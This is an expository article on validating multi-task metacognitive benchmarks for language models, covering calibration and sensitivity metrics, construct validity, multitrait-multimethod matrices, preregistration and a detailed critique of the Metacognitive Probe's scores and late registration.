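# Validating a multi-task metacognitive benchmark for language models when few models are available

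## What a confidence benchmark measures and what validating it means

Metacognition is the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking. Psychologists have long studied it by asking people questions and then how sure they are of their answers. Researchers have recently begun to do the same with large language models. A metacognitive benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with scoring rules, that measures how a model's confidence relates to the correctness of its answers. One task may ask for the probability that an answer is correct, while another may let the model withdraw an answer, bet on it, or ask for help before answering.

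The result matters to people who deploy these models because they use confidence to decide which answers need checking. A company might send every answer with a stated confidence below 80 to a human reviewer. If the model gives a confidence of 100 for right and wrong answers alike, the reviewer never sees the wrong ones.

A task's score may not measure what the task's name suggests. A high score on a "calibration" task could come from good self-assessment, from general ability, or from a scoring rule that happens to reward a particular habit in how a model reports numbers. Validating the task means finding out which of these explains the score. Psychologists usually do this by comparing the scores of many people, often hundreds, but the builder of a model benchmark may have only 5 to 50 models.

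### Monitoring and control

Several of these benchmarks start from a framework that the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published in 1990. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the framework as having an object level that performs the task and a meta-level that oversees it. Monitoring carries information about accuracy up to the meta-level, and control sends adjustments back down. Either can occur without the other. A person who senses that an answer may be wrong but hands it in anyway is monitoring without control, while someone who withdraws nearly every answer, right or wrong, is exercising control without monitoring.

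Cacioli's battery adapts a design from human memory research, in which people answer a question and then decide whether to volunteer the answer or withhold it. After most items the model must choose to keep or withdraw its answer, and to bet or not to bet that it is correct. The main statistic is the withdraw delta:

Δ = P(withdraw | wrong answer) − P(withdraw | right answer)

A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a delta of 0.30. A model that withdraws nearly all of its answers, or nearly none, has a delta near zero. In another task, the model chooses before answering whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Declining therefore has a higher expected score than answering directly when the chance of being right is below one in four.

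Keeping, withdrawing and betting are acts of control, and the researcher infers monitoring from them. This inference is uncertain because a model that never withdraws may have no signal about its errors, or it may have one and follow a policy of always committing. Asking for a numerical confidence rating avoids the effect of that policy, but models tend to give ratings near the top of the scale.

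The word "metacognition" is also used loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no agreed definition for language models and many papers that apply the term to any step in which a model revises its own output. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) separates two senses. In the strict sense, metacognition is agreement between a system's reported confidence and its internal degree of belief, which a researcher would have to estimate from token probabilities or repeated sampling. In the behavioural sense, it is agreement between reported confidence and external correctness. Benchmarks that have an answer key and record only replies can measure metacognition in the behavioural sense, which is what "monitoring" means from here on.

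### Calibration and sensitivity

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) distinguishes calibration from metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the paper's example, a participant reports 100% confidence for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. Sensitivity is perfect because a threshold between 99% and 100% separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but calibration is very poor because every answer given 99% confidence is wrong.

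Researchers use different statistics for the two. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence, written as a proportion, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The usual measure of sensitivity is the Type-2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). "Type 2" refers to a judgement about one's own answer, as opposed to the "type 1" judgement that produced it. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the Type-2 AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. Ties count as half, and a score of 0.5 is chance level.

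Suppose two models answer the same ten questions. Both get the first seven right and the last three wrong.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Model A, confidence | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B, confidence | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 90 | 85 |

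For model A, each right answer contributes (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and each wrong one (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49. Model A's Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.210. Model B's seven right answers add a total of 0.0275, but its three errors add 0.9025 + 0.8100 + 0.7225 = 2.435. Its Brier score is 0.246, which is worse.

The AUROC compares the confidence of every right answer with that of every wrong one, here 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the right answer has higher confidence and 0.5 if the two tie. All of model A's pairs tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. For model B, two right answers have higher confidence than the error at 95 and three tie with it, which gives 3.5. Five have higher confidence than the error at 90 and two tie with it, which gives 6. All seven have higher confidence than the error at 85, which gives 7. The total is 16.5 out of 21, so model B's AUROC is 0.786, clearly higher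 than model A's.

The reason for the disagreement shows when one splits the Brier score into three parts, as Allan Murphy did in 1973:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the share of right answers at that level. Resolution is how far those shares spread around overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models. Model A's miscalibration and resolution are both zero, so its score is 0.21. Model B's score is 0.1046 − 0.0683 + 0.2100 = 0.2463, because its overconfidence raises the score more than its resolution lowers it. Subtracting 20 points from each of model B's ratings lowers its Brier score to 0.192, which is better than model A's, but leaves its AUROC at 0.786 because the order of the answers does not change.

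Which model is better depends on the use. Model A is better for someone who reads the number as a probability. A team that can check only a few answers and wants to start with the doubtful ones needs model B.

The keep-or-withdraw response can be scored the same way. If "keep" counts as high confidence and "withdraw" as low, the AUROC is (1 + Δ) / 2, where Δ is the withdraw delta, so a delta of 0.30 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.65. This makes it easy to compare with the AUROC from confidence ratings, although it is based on a decision rather than a rating.

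Two models can differ in type-2 AUROC only because one is better at the task. Servajean and Servajean point out that performance on the question limits how much information is available for judging the answer afterwards. Psychologists usually correct for this with meta-d′. Plain d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would have needed to produce the observed confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ measures efficiency, and a value of 1 means that confidence used all the available information. The method suits two-choice tasks and relies on assumptions about how evidence turns into confidence. Recent work has also cast doubt on whether the ratio is independent of task performance.

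### What construct validity asks

Monitoring is a construct, an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly but postulate and expect to affect test performance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that such attributes need their own kind of validation when no single outcome or agreed pool of test content fully defines them. Correlating confidence with errors is enough if a developer only wants to predict errors on one set of questions, but other explanations of the score matter once the developer claims that it measures monitoring. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of monitoring over those other explanations.

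In their worked example, a test, X, correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. In further results, X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness. Its correlations with social class, vocational aim and value orientation are negligible, which makes it hard to maintain that X measures ambition.

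The example includes most of the kinds of evidence that a benchmark needs. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct, such as X and the older anxiety scale, or a confidence rating and a wager. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure is distinct from measures of other constructs. Campbell and Fiske later put both in a single matrix. For a confidence task, the most obvious of these other constructs is general capability, because stronger models may do better on almost any test. External validity is evidence that scores relate to outcomes outside the benchmark and hold for new items, formats and models.

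### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what all this evidence is meant to establish. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of predicted relations among constructs and observations, and a test is valid to the extent that its correlations match those predictions. Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane focused instead on how people interpret and use scores. In their view, validation examines the argument that leads from a score to its interpretation and use, and every assumption in that argument is open to challenge. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a causal account, in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

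Freiesleben (2026) argues for the first account in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Freiesleben considers the causal account too demanding because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond producing behaviour that resembles it. Research on model internals has so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow things, such as addition or a particular place name. Messick and Kane's account avoids that problem but does little to help work out what the construct is, and Kane himself grants that theoretical constructs usually need a network to support the argument. A network translates the meaning of a term into statistical constraints that can be checked against test scores.

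Researchers must draw up the network before building the tests, and few psychologists do. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that researchers use the term "construct validity" widely but seldom follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify it. The theory behind the network also comes from studies of people, not language models. Freiesleben accepts this as a starting point, partly because readers will understand words such as "reasoning" in their human sense however a benchmark defines them.

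When a correlation is lower than predicted, the fault may lie in either test or in the theory, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which, as Cronbach and Meehl conceded in 1955. Freiesleben advises suspecting the benchmark first, since benchmark design is less mature than theory. The problem is harder than usual for metacognition because Nelson and Narens' theory allows monitoring and control to diverge. A weak correlation between a rating task and a withdrawal task could therefore be evidence against the tests, or it could be what the theory permits. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity only by predicting beforehand which specific tasks should agree.

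Borsboom objects to the whole approach because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, its visible effects will include systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. That seems a fair defence, though it means the network account helps more to rule out bad claims than to prove good ones. The account also depends on being able to estimate the correlations.

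### Thousands of answers, one point per model

Freiesleben counts it as an advantage of language models that researchers can easily run more tasks on the same model, whereas human participants tire. This is true, but if each row of the data is a model and each column is a task, running more tasks adds columns without adding rows.

To correlate two tasks, a researcher plots each model as one point, using its scores on the two tasks as coordinates. The panel is the set of models tested, and N is the number of models in it, so a panel of eight gives eight points. Lengthening both tasks from 12 items to 1,200 would fix each point's position more precisely but would not add any points. Adding tasks does not increase N either. Five tasks yield 10 pairwise correlations and thirteen yield 78, but all of them are computed from the same few models.

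The published studies have far more observations than models. Oliveira's Probe collects 78 scored responses from each of 8 models, for a total of 624. Cacioli's Monitoring Battery has 10,480 evaluations of 20 models, and the Profile Atlas has 46,157 scored observations of 33 models. Hou, Jiang and colleagues' *CogBattery* (2026) recorded 366,606 steps from 54 models on adapted psychology experiments. Wang's *MIRROR* (2026) has roughly 250,000 evaluation instances, but a correlation can use at most 16 points, and fewer where an experiment covered only part of the panel. Petrova, Burden and Wynne's *MetaLoop* tested 460 people and 12 models, so its human data have far more rows than its model data.

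Items do count as observations for within-model questions, such as whether one model's confidence tracks its correctness. A hundred items then provide roughly a hundred observations, or fewer if their content overlaps. Whether two tasks rank models in the same way is a between-model question, for which the observations are models. A study with many items but few models can therefore answer within-model questions well while providing almost no evidence on between-model ones.

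### The Metacognitive Probe

Rafael Oliveira, an independent researcher, published the paper on the Probe in May 2026. The benchmark was already live by mid-April on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions and benchmarks. It is a good case to work through because it is small, and Oliveira publishes its scores in full and discusses its failures openly. He calls it exploratory and says it is not a validated scale of metacognition. Each of its five tasks gives a score from 0 to 100.

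| Task | Items | What the model does | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1-CC, Confidence Calibration | 24 | Answers a question and rates its confidence from 1 to 10 | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
| T2-EV, Epistemic Vigilance | 20 | Looks for errors in a short piece of reasoning, or judges a source | Share of items judged correctly |
| T3-KB, Knowledge Boundary | 10 | States whether it can answer a question, and why, with a confidence from 1 to 10 | Share of correct judgements; the confidence does not count |
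| T4-CR, Calibration Range | 12 | Answers a factual question with a confidence from 0 to 100 | Brier score, less two penalties |
| T5-RCV, Reasoning-Chain Validation | 12 | Looks for a faulty step in a worked solution | Share of solutions judged correctly |

Two of the five tasks, T2-EV and T5-RCV, do not elicit the model's confidence. They measure how well it finds mistakes in text that someone else supplied, which is a different skill from judging its own answers. A third, T3-KB, elicits confidence but does not use it in the score. Stated confidence affects the score only in T1-CC and T4-CR.

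T1-CC uses the Pearson correlation r between confidence and correctness, with correctness coded as 0 or 1. The formula (r + 1) / 2 × 100 converts r to the reporting scale, so 50 means no correlation and 88 means an r of 0.76. As Oliveira acknowledges, the task comes closer to measuring sensitivity than calibration, despite its name. Raising or lowering every confidence rating by the same amount doesn't change r. Model B from the ten-question example has an r of 0.51 and would score 75 despite its heavy overconfidence. Model A, which gives the same confidence on every question, would score near 50.

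T4-CR starts from (1 − Brier score) × 100, so higher is better. Oliveira then deducts up to 20 points if the standard deviation of the confidence ratings falls below a threshold, and up to 10 if their range falls below another. Both deductions grow linearly as the spread shrinks to zero. Oliveira includes them because a model that answers "100" every time can still get a moderate Brier score, although its ratings give the user no information. The main text omits the exact thresholds, to make it harder for developers to train towards them, but gives candidate values of 8 to 12 for the standard deviation and 48 to 52 for the range. With thresholds of 10 and 50, model A would drop from 79 to 49 and model B from 75 to about 58, reversing their order under the Brier score alone. T4-CR therefore depends on accuracy, calibration and the spread of the ratings, and a correlation with it could come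 from any of the three.

Oliveira describes the scoring rule for T3-KB in two ways. In the summary, a model earns a point for saying "I know" on an item it gets right or "I don't know" on one it gets wrong. In the worked example, it earns a point when its judgement matches an answer key. The second version fits the example prompt better, because the prompt never asks the model to answer the question. That version tests whether a model knows which questions are answerable more than whether it knows its own limits. Oliveira treats the task as unproven and bases no headline claim on it.

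The panel has eight models from five developers: two from Anthropic (the Claude models), three from Google (the Gemini models and Gemma), and one each from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Their scores come from the Kaggle leaderboard of 16 April 2026.

| Model | T1-CC | T2-EV | T3-KB | T4-CR | T5-RCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76 | 82 | 77 | 88 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 86 | 84 | 79 | 82 |
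| GLM-5 | 78 | 79 | 81 | 71 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 83 | 75 | 62 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73 | 77 | 61 | 57 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88 | 86 | 72 | 41 | 66 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B (Thinking) | 81 | 72 | 73 | 53 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72 | 74 | 75 | 62 | 47 |

These forty numbers are the Probe's only between-model evidence about how its tasks relate to one another. Scores vary much more on some tasks than on others, ranging from 72 to 88 on T1-CC and from 41 to 88 on T4-CR. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest score on T1-CC and the lowest on T4-CR.

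### Six study designs

The larger studies differ from the Probe in the kind of response they collect as well as in panel size. The Profile Atlas tests many models with a single confidence prompt on 1,500 multiple-choice questions in six subject groups. It can compare subjects but has no second response format to check the first against. CogBattery has the largest panel, but only two of its thirteen tasks elicit anything like confidence. MIRROR comes closest to a direct comparison of formats because it presents the same underlying questions through five response channels, each in a fresh conversation.

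| Study | Tasks | Models | Confidence response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive Probe, Oliveira | 5 | 8 | Ratings from 1 to 10 or 0 to 100; none in two tasks |
| MetaLoop, Petrova and colleagues | 7 | 12 | Calibration judgements, wagers, abstention |
| MIRROR, Wang | 8 experiments | 16 | Wager, opt-out, choice of difficulty, handing over to a tool, hedging language |
| Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, Cacioli | 6 | 20 | Keep or withdraw, bet or no bet; in one task also answer, hint or decline |
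| Metacognitive Profile Atlas, Cacioli | 1, across 6 subject groups | 33 | Rating from 0 to 100 |
| CogBattery, Hou and colleagues | 13 | 54 | A rating in one task, a low or high wager in another |

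## Choosing the claims and the evidence they need

People can draw conclusions of very different strength from the same benchmark scores. Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that more ambitious claims need more evidence. Using a language model to classify text may require only evidence that it is accurate and reliable, whereas saying that the model has a psychological attribute also requires evidence about what the score means. Claims based on a metacognitive benchmark range from describing one model to predicting how it will behave in use.

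### Five claims

| Claim | Example from the Probe | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This model shows this pattern on these items | Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a confidence of 95 or 100 on all twelve T4-CR questions | Correctly marked responses, and the same pattern when the model runs again |
| These models rank in this order | Claude Sonnet 4.6 is better than Claude Opus 4.6 | Differences larger than the variation between runs and between sets of items |
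| These two tasks measure different things | T1-CC and T4-CR measure different things | A low correlation across many models, with both tasks reliable |
| The tasks together measure metacognition | The five tasks measure metacognition | Agreement between different response methods, and separation from general capability |
| The score predicts behaviour in use | Models with high T4-CR scores send more of their errors to a human reviewer | Outcomes from outside the benchmark |

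Oliveira's main result is a 47-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on T1-CC and T4-CR, measured on 36 questions. A claim about one model needs no other models, but it needs enough questions. In the Profile Atlas, Cacioli found a reliable pattern across the 33 models as a group, with confidence separating right from wrong answers best in applied professional subjects and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. But the profiles of individual models were too unreliable to interpret, even with 1,500 questions per model.

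Small decisions can change rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 82.0 to 80.75 on the mean of four Probe tasks, which leaves out T3-KB. Adding T3-KB puts Opus ahead by 81.4 to 81.0. Using the previous version of T2-EV instead also puts Opus ahead, by 80.5 to 79.75. Oliveira doesn't claim that either model is better.

To show that two tasks measure different things, a researcher needs a low correlation that can't be explained by noise or by the small number of models. Across the 20 models of the Monitoring Battery, Cacioli reports a correlation of 0.17 between judging an answer after giving it and deciding beforehand whether to answer, and describes the two as apparently dissociable. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.57, so a fairly strong relation remains possible. Cacioli acknowledges that the interval is wide and bases the claim mainly on examples of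 individual models.

The claim that several tasks measure metacognition has the opposite problem, because scores on different tasks could correlate only because they all reflect how confident a model usually is. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that models that are more confident than others on one benchmark tend to be more confident on other benchmarks too, while average confidence correlates poorly with average performance. Brier-based scores are especially vulnerable to this problem because they depend on the overall level of confidence.

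Showing that a benchmark predicts behaviour in use requires data on that behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared what models reported about themselves with ratings of 2,500 responses to behavioural prompts and found a gap between the two. A benchmark could predict behaviour without measuring metacognition, and a company that only wants to predict errors could still use it.

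### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A task score depends on what the task measures and also on how the task collects the answer. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called every test a "trait-method unit" for this reason. If two tests correlate, they may share a trait or they may share a method, and those two tests alone cannot show which. Campbell and Fiske's solution was to measure at least two traits by at least two methods each and set out all the correlations in one matrix. They proposed four criteria:

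1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate significantly, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. These correlations should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods the researcher uses.

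The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity. Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence of validity when the methods are more different. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum, with agreement between very similar methods at the reliability end and agreement between very different methods at the validity end. Agreement between a rating from 1 to 10 and a rating from 0 to 100 is near the reliability end.

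Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the criteria rely on raw correlations, which mix real relations with measurement error, and have no formal significance tests. They propose a statistical model that estimates each trait from several indicators, and demonstrate it on 18,047 cases. Twenty language models are too few to fit a statistical model of that kind, so the builder of a benchmark that size has to use the original criteria as a guide.

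### A matrix for monitoring and knowledge

The design needs a way to measure both monitoring and general knowledge with each response method. One option is to have the model judge its own answers for the monitoring score and statements written by someone else for the knowledge score, using different questions for the two. It can judge them in three ways:

- **Stated confidence:** it gives the probability that the answer or statement is correct.
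- **Token probability:** the researcher reads off the probability that the model assigns to the word "true" as its next word when asked whether the answer or statement is true.
- **Keep or withdraw:** it keeps or withdraws its own answer, and keeps or deletes the supplied statement.

Every score is an AUROC. The monitoring scores measure how well right answers are separated from wrong ones, and the knowledge scores measure how well true statements are separated from false ones. A model that states a confidence of 100 for everything gets 0.5 on both stated-confidence scores, whatever it knows. This method effect makes the two scores rise and fall together across models.

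A factor model shows how large the effect can be. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses one for benchmark scores, treating each score as a weighted sum of unobserved factors plus error. With one factor for the construct and another for the method, the model is:

score = a × construct + m × method + error

Suppose all the variables have a variance of 1 and the methods are independent of one another and of the constructs. Two monitoring scores from different methods then correlate at a₁ × a₂. A monitoring score and a knowledge score from the same method correlate at a × b × φ + m², where b is the weight of knowledge in the knowledge score, φ is the correlation between the two constructs, and m is the same for both scores. If the methods differ, the m² term disappears.

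In this invented matrix, construct weights range from 0.70 to 0.90, method weights range from 0.25 to 0.35, and φ is 0.30. M stands for monitoring and K for knowledge. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between measures of the same construct by different methods are in bold.

| | Confidence M | Confidence K | Token M | Token K | Keep M | Keep K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence M | (0.84) | | | | | |
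| Confidence K | 0.31 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Token M | **0.60** | 0.18 | (0.86) | | | |
| Token K | 0.22 | **0.72** | 0.27 | (0.92) | | |
| Keep M | **0.56** | 0.17 | **0.53** | 0.19 | (0.80) | |
| Keep K | 0.19 | **0.64** | 0.18 | **0.72** | 0.29 | (0.86) |

The three monitoring scores correlate with one another at 0.53 to 0.60. Monitoring and knowledge correlate at only 0.17 to 0.22 when the methods differ and 0.27 to 0.31 when they are the same, so the matrix meets the first three criteria. The fourth criterion needs at least three constructs, because two constructs have only one relation between them, so there is no pattern to compare.

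A second invented matrix has the same reliabilities and φ, but its construct weights range from 0.35 to 0.55 and its method weights from 0.65 to 0.75.

| | Confidence M | Confidence K | Token M | Token K | Keep M | Keep K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence M | (0.84) | | | | | |
| Confidence K | 0.62 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Token M | **0.16** | 0.06 | (0.86) | | | |
| Token K | 0.07 | **0.28** | 0.49 | (0.92) | | |
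| Keep M | **0.14** | 0.05 | **0.14** | 0.06 | (0.80) | |
| Keep K | 0.06 | **0.25** | 0.06 | **0.28** | 0.62 | (0.86) |

Monitoring and knowledge now correlate at 0.62 when both scores come from stated confidence. The shared method contributes 0.56 of this (0.75²), and the relationship between the traits contributes only 0.06 (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30). Monitoring scores from different methods correlate at no more than 0.16. The second criterion still holds, because measures that share neither trait nor method correlate at only 0.05 to 0.07. The third fails, because 0.16 is far below 0.62.

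A researcher who collected only confidence ratings would have only the 0.62, which would look like evidence that monitoring is mostly knowledge. If both tasks had "monitoring" in their names, the same number would look like evidence of convergent validity.

Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test of the same traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated more strongly (0.63 to 0.78) than peer ratings and test scores for the same trait (0.10 to 0.16).

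Language-model benchmarks show a similar effect. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to the rankings. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format (coefficient 0.275) predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did (0.138). When the researchers classified format only by whether another language model did the scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

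A matrix can also fail because measures of different traits correlate too strongly with one another. Campbell and Fiske's example is a test of social intelligence whose subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, less than they correlated with subtests of ordinary mental ability. Desai and colleagues could not separate knowledge benchmarks from reasoning benchmarks. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The equivalent for monitoring would be a model that judges its own answers exactly as well as it judges anyone else's statements, so that measuring monitoring would add nothing to measuring knowledge.

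Most providers of leading commercial models do not release token probabilities, so including the method that needs them shrinks the panel. The other two methods may not be independent, since training that makes a model sound sure could both raise its ratings and stop it from withdrawing answers. A panel of eight models would often be too small to tell the two matrices apart.

### What benchmark papers usually report

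Few benchmark papers come close to meeting this standard. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of six leading conferences for papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Keyword search, automated screening and manual checks reduced 46,114 articles to 445, which 29 experts coded.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
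|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares with benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compares with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% figure is generous because Bean and colleagues counted arguments as well as data, including authors' suggestions that their design better captured users' intentions. Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned phenomena whose meaning is contested, and metacognition would surely be among these. The coding was also imperfect. On 46 papers that two reviewers read, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. Still, no plausible coding error would raise the 16% figure enough to make it common practice, and even a ranking is hard to defend without estimates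 of uncertainty.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

- Define the phenomenon, and measure any components separately.
- Measure only that phenomenon, and control for skills such as following a required format.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused datasets.
- Check whether the items have leaked into training data, and keep some items private.
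- Use statistical methods to compare models.
- Analyse the errors.
- Justify the benchmark's construct validity, including by comparison with similar benchmarks.

Controlling for format is perhaps the most useful of these for a confidence benchmark, because ratings, wagers and withdrawals each elicit different response habits. None of the eight involves stating beforehand which results would count against the benchmark. Without that step, almost any matrix can seem to support the benchmark, because Nelson and Narens' theory allows monitoring and control to diverge.

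### Writing predictions before the data

A usable prediction names the two scores and gives the expected sign, a threshold, and the result that would refute it. Campbell and Fiske gave no numerical thresholds, so researchers have to choose their own and explain them. A builder who expected the first of the invented matrices might write:

| Correlation | Expected sign | Supports the claim | Refutes the claim |
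|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by stated confidence with monitoring by keep or withdraw | Positive | Whole interval above 0.50 | Whole interval below 0.50 |
| Monitoring by stated confidence with knowledge by keep or withdraw | Positive but weak | Whole interval below 0.40 | Whole interval above 0.40 |
| The first correlation minus that between monitoring and knowledge, both by stated confidence | Positive | Whole interval above 0 | Whole interval below 0 |

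So 0.50 is the smallest correlation that counts as convergence, and 0.40 is the largest at which the constructs still count as distinct. The last row tests Campbell and Fiske's third criterion. An interval that includes the threshold leaves the question open, which will happen often in small panels. For instance, a correlation of 0.60 from 20 models has a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.82. Applying the thresholds to the estimate alone would give more verdicts, but many of them would be due to chance.

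Preregistration means depositing such a plan publicly, with a date, before collecting the data. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* separates directional predictions, which show how the hypothesis came from the theory, from analysis plans, which show how the researcher will produce the evidence. Researchers often register the two together. A benchmark needs both, because a prediction that monitoring tasks will correlate means little if the builder can still choose among three scoring rules.

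Researchers testing language models have many such choices to make. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether models show anchoring, a bias towards a number they have just seen, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. Results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse, so a researcher could have reported either. In Vaccaro's template, researchers specify exact model versions, settings, the full text of prompts, and rules for refused or malformed responses. Such rules matter for the Probe because its code enters a confidence of 50 when a rating is missing. No ratings were missing from the 96 T4-CR responses, but this rule could change the scores in a panel with models that follow instructions less reliably.

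Researchers using the template also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This matters because a plan dated before the final run may still be based on many earlier runs. A researcher cannot see human participants' data before recruiting them, but anyone can query a released model at any time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) therefore proposes registering a plan and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

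They tested the idea on two tasks where the true effect was zero, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. After registration, six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one. About a quarter of the false effects carried over, so the protection is substantial but incomplete.

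Each new model adds only one data point to a correlation between tasks. To test claims about such correlations, a builder would have to register a rule covering the next 20 or so eligible models and wait for them, or set aside released models that nobody has yet run on the benchmark. If scores are already public, the plan should at least state which scores the researcher has seen. Prior knowledge of the data can bias both the hypotheses and the analysis, so van den Akker and colleagues offer a template for registering new analyses of existing data.

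### The Probe's late registration

Oliveira wrote down three hypotheses with thresholds. One was that T1-CC and T2-EV would be nearly uncorrelated, and another set a reliability threshold that no task fully met. The third was that people with more education would score higher, with a rank correlation of at least 0.30. Among 69 people, the correlation was −0.07, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.10. The whole interval is below the threshold, and Oliveira abandoned the idea that the Probe tracks stages of human development. The test was weaker than it looks because 97% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so education varied little.

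According to Oliveira, the plan entered the project's code repository before he collected the human data in March 2026. He wrote the document for the Open Science Framework, a public registry, only afterwards, and he calls it retroactive. It records several departures from the plan:

- He replaced the T3-KB items after their scores correlated at 0.97 with ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark. The average score fell from 82.1 to 70.0.
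- He revised the marking rules for T1-CC and T5-RCV repeatedly.
- He set the thresholds for the T4-CR penalties after seeing the eight models' results.
- He tried a 40-item version of T1-CC and went back to 24 items.

Oliveira designed the replacement T3-KB items to bring the task's correlation with ARC-Challenge below 0.50. Replacing the items was reasonable, but a lower correlation is therefore no longer independent evidence that the task measures something other than general capability. In his later table the correlation is still 0.54, with estimated ARC scores for three of the models.

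The penalty thresholds matter more because they affect the main result. Oliveira tried nine pairs of thresholds and found gaps for Flash of between 30 and 56 points. Without penalties, Flash's twelve published ratings, eight of them on answers marked correct, give a T4-CR score of about 67, though Oliveira reports 60. With a score of 67, the gap from Flash's T1-CC score would be 21 points instead of 47. The ratings show that Flash's confidence is nearly constant, but more than half of the gap comes from a penalty rule that Oliveira tuned on the same eight models. The gap was also not among the three hypotheses, so it is an exploratory finding. An earlier draft featured a 61-point gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that gap shrank to 23 points under later versions of the tasks, and Oliveira openly withdrew the finding.

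A late registration still fixes the rules for the next round and lets readers compare the reported analysis with the registered one. The education test also has some support from the repository's dates and from the fact that its result went against the author. But a late registration cannot show that a threshold was set before the scores it was applied to, or how many versions the author tried. The live tasks have version numbers from 61 to 86, so the author could have made many choices that no document records.

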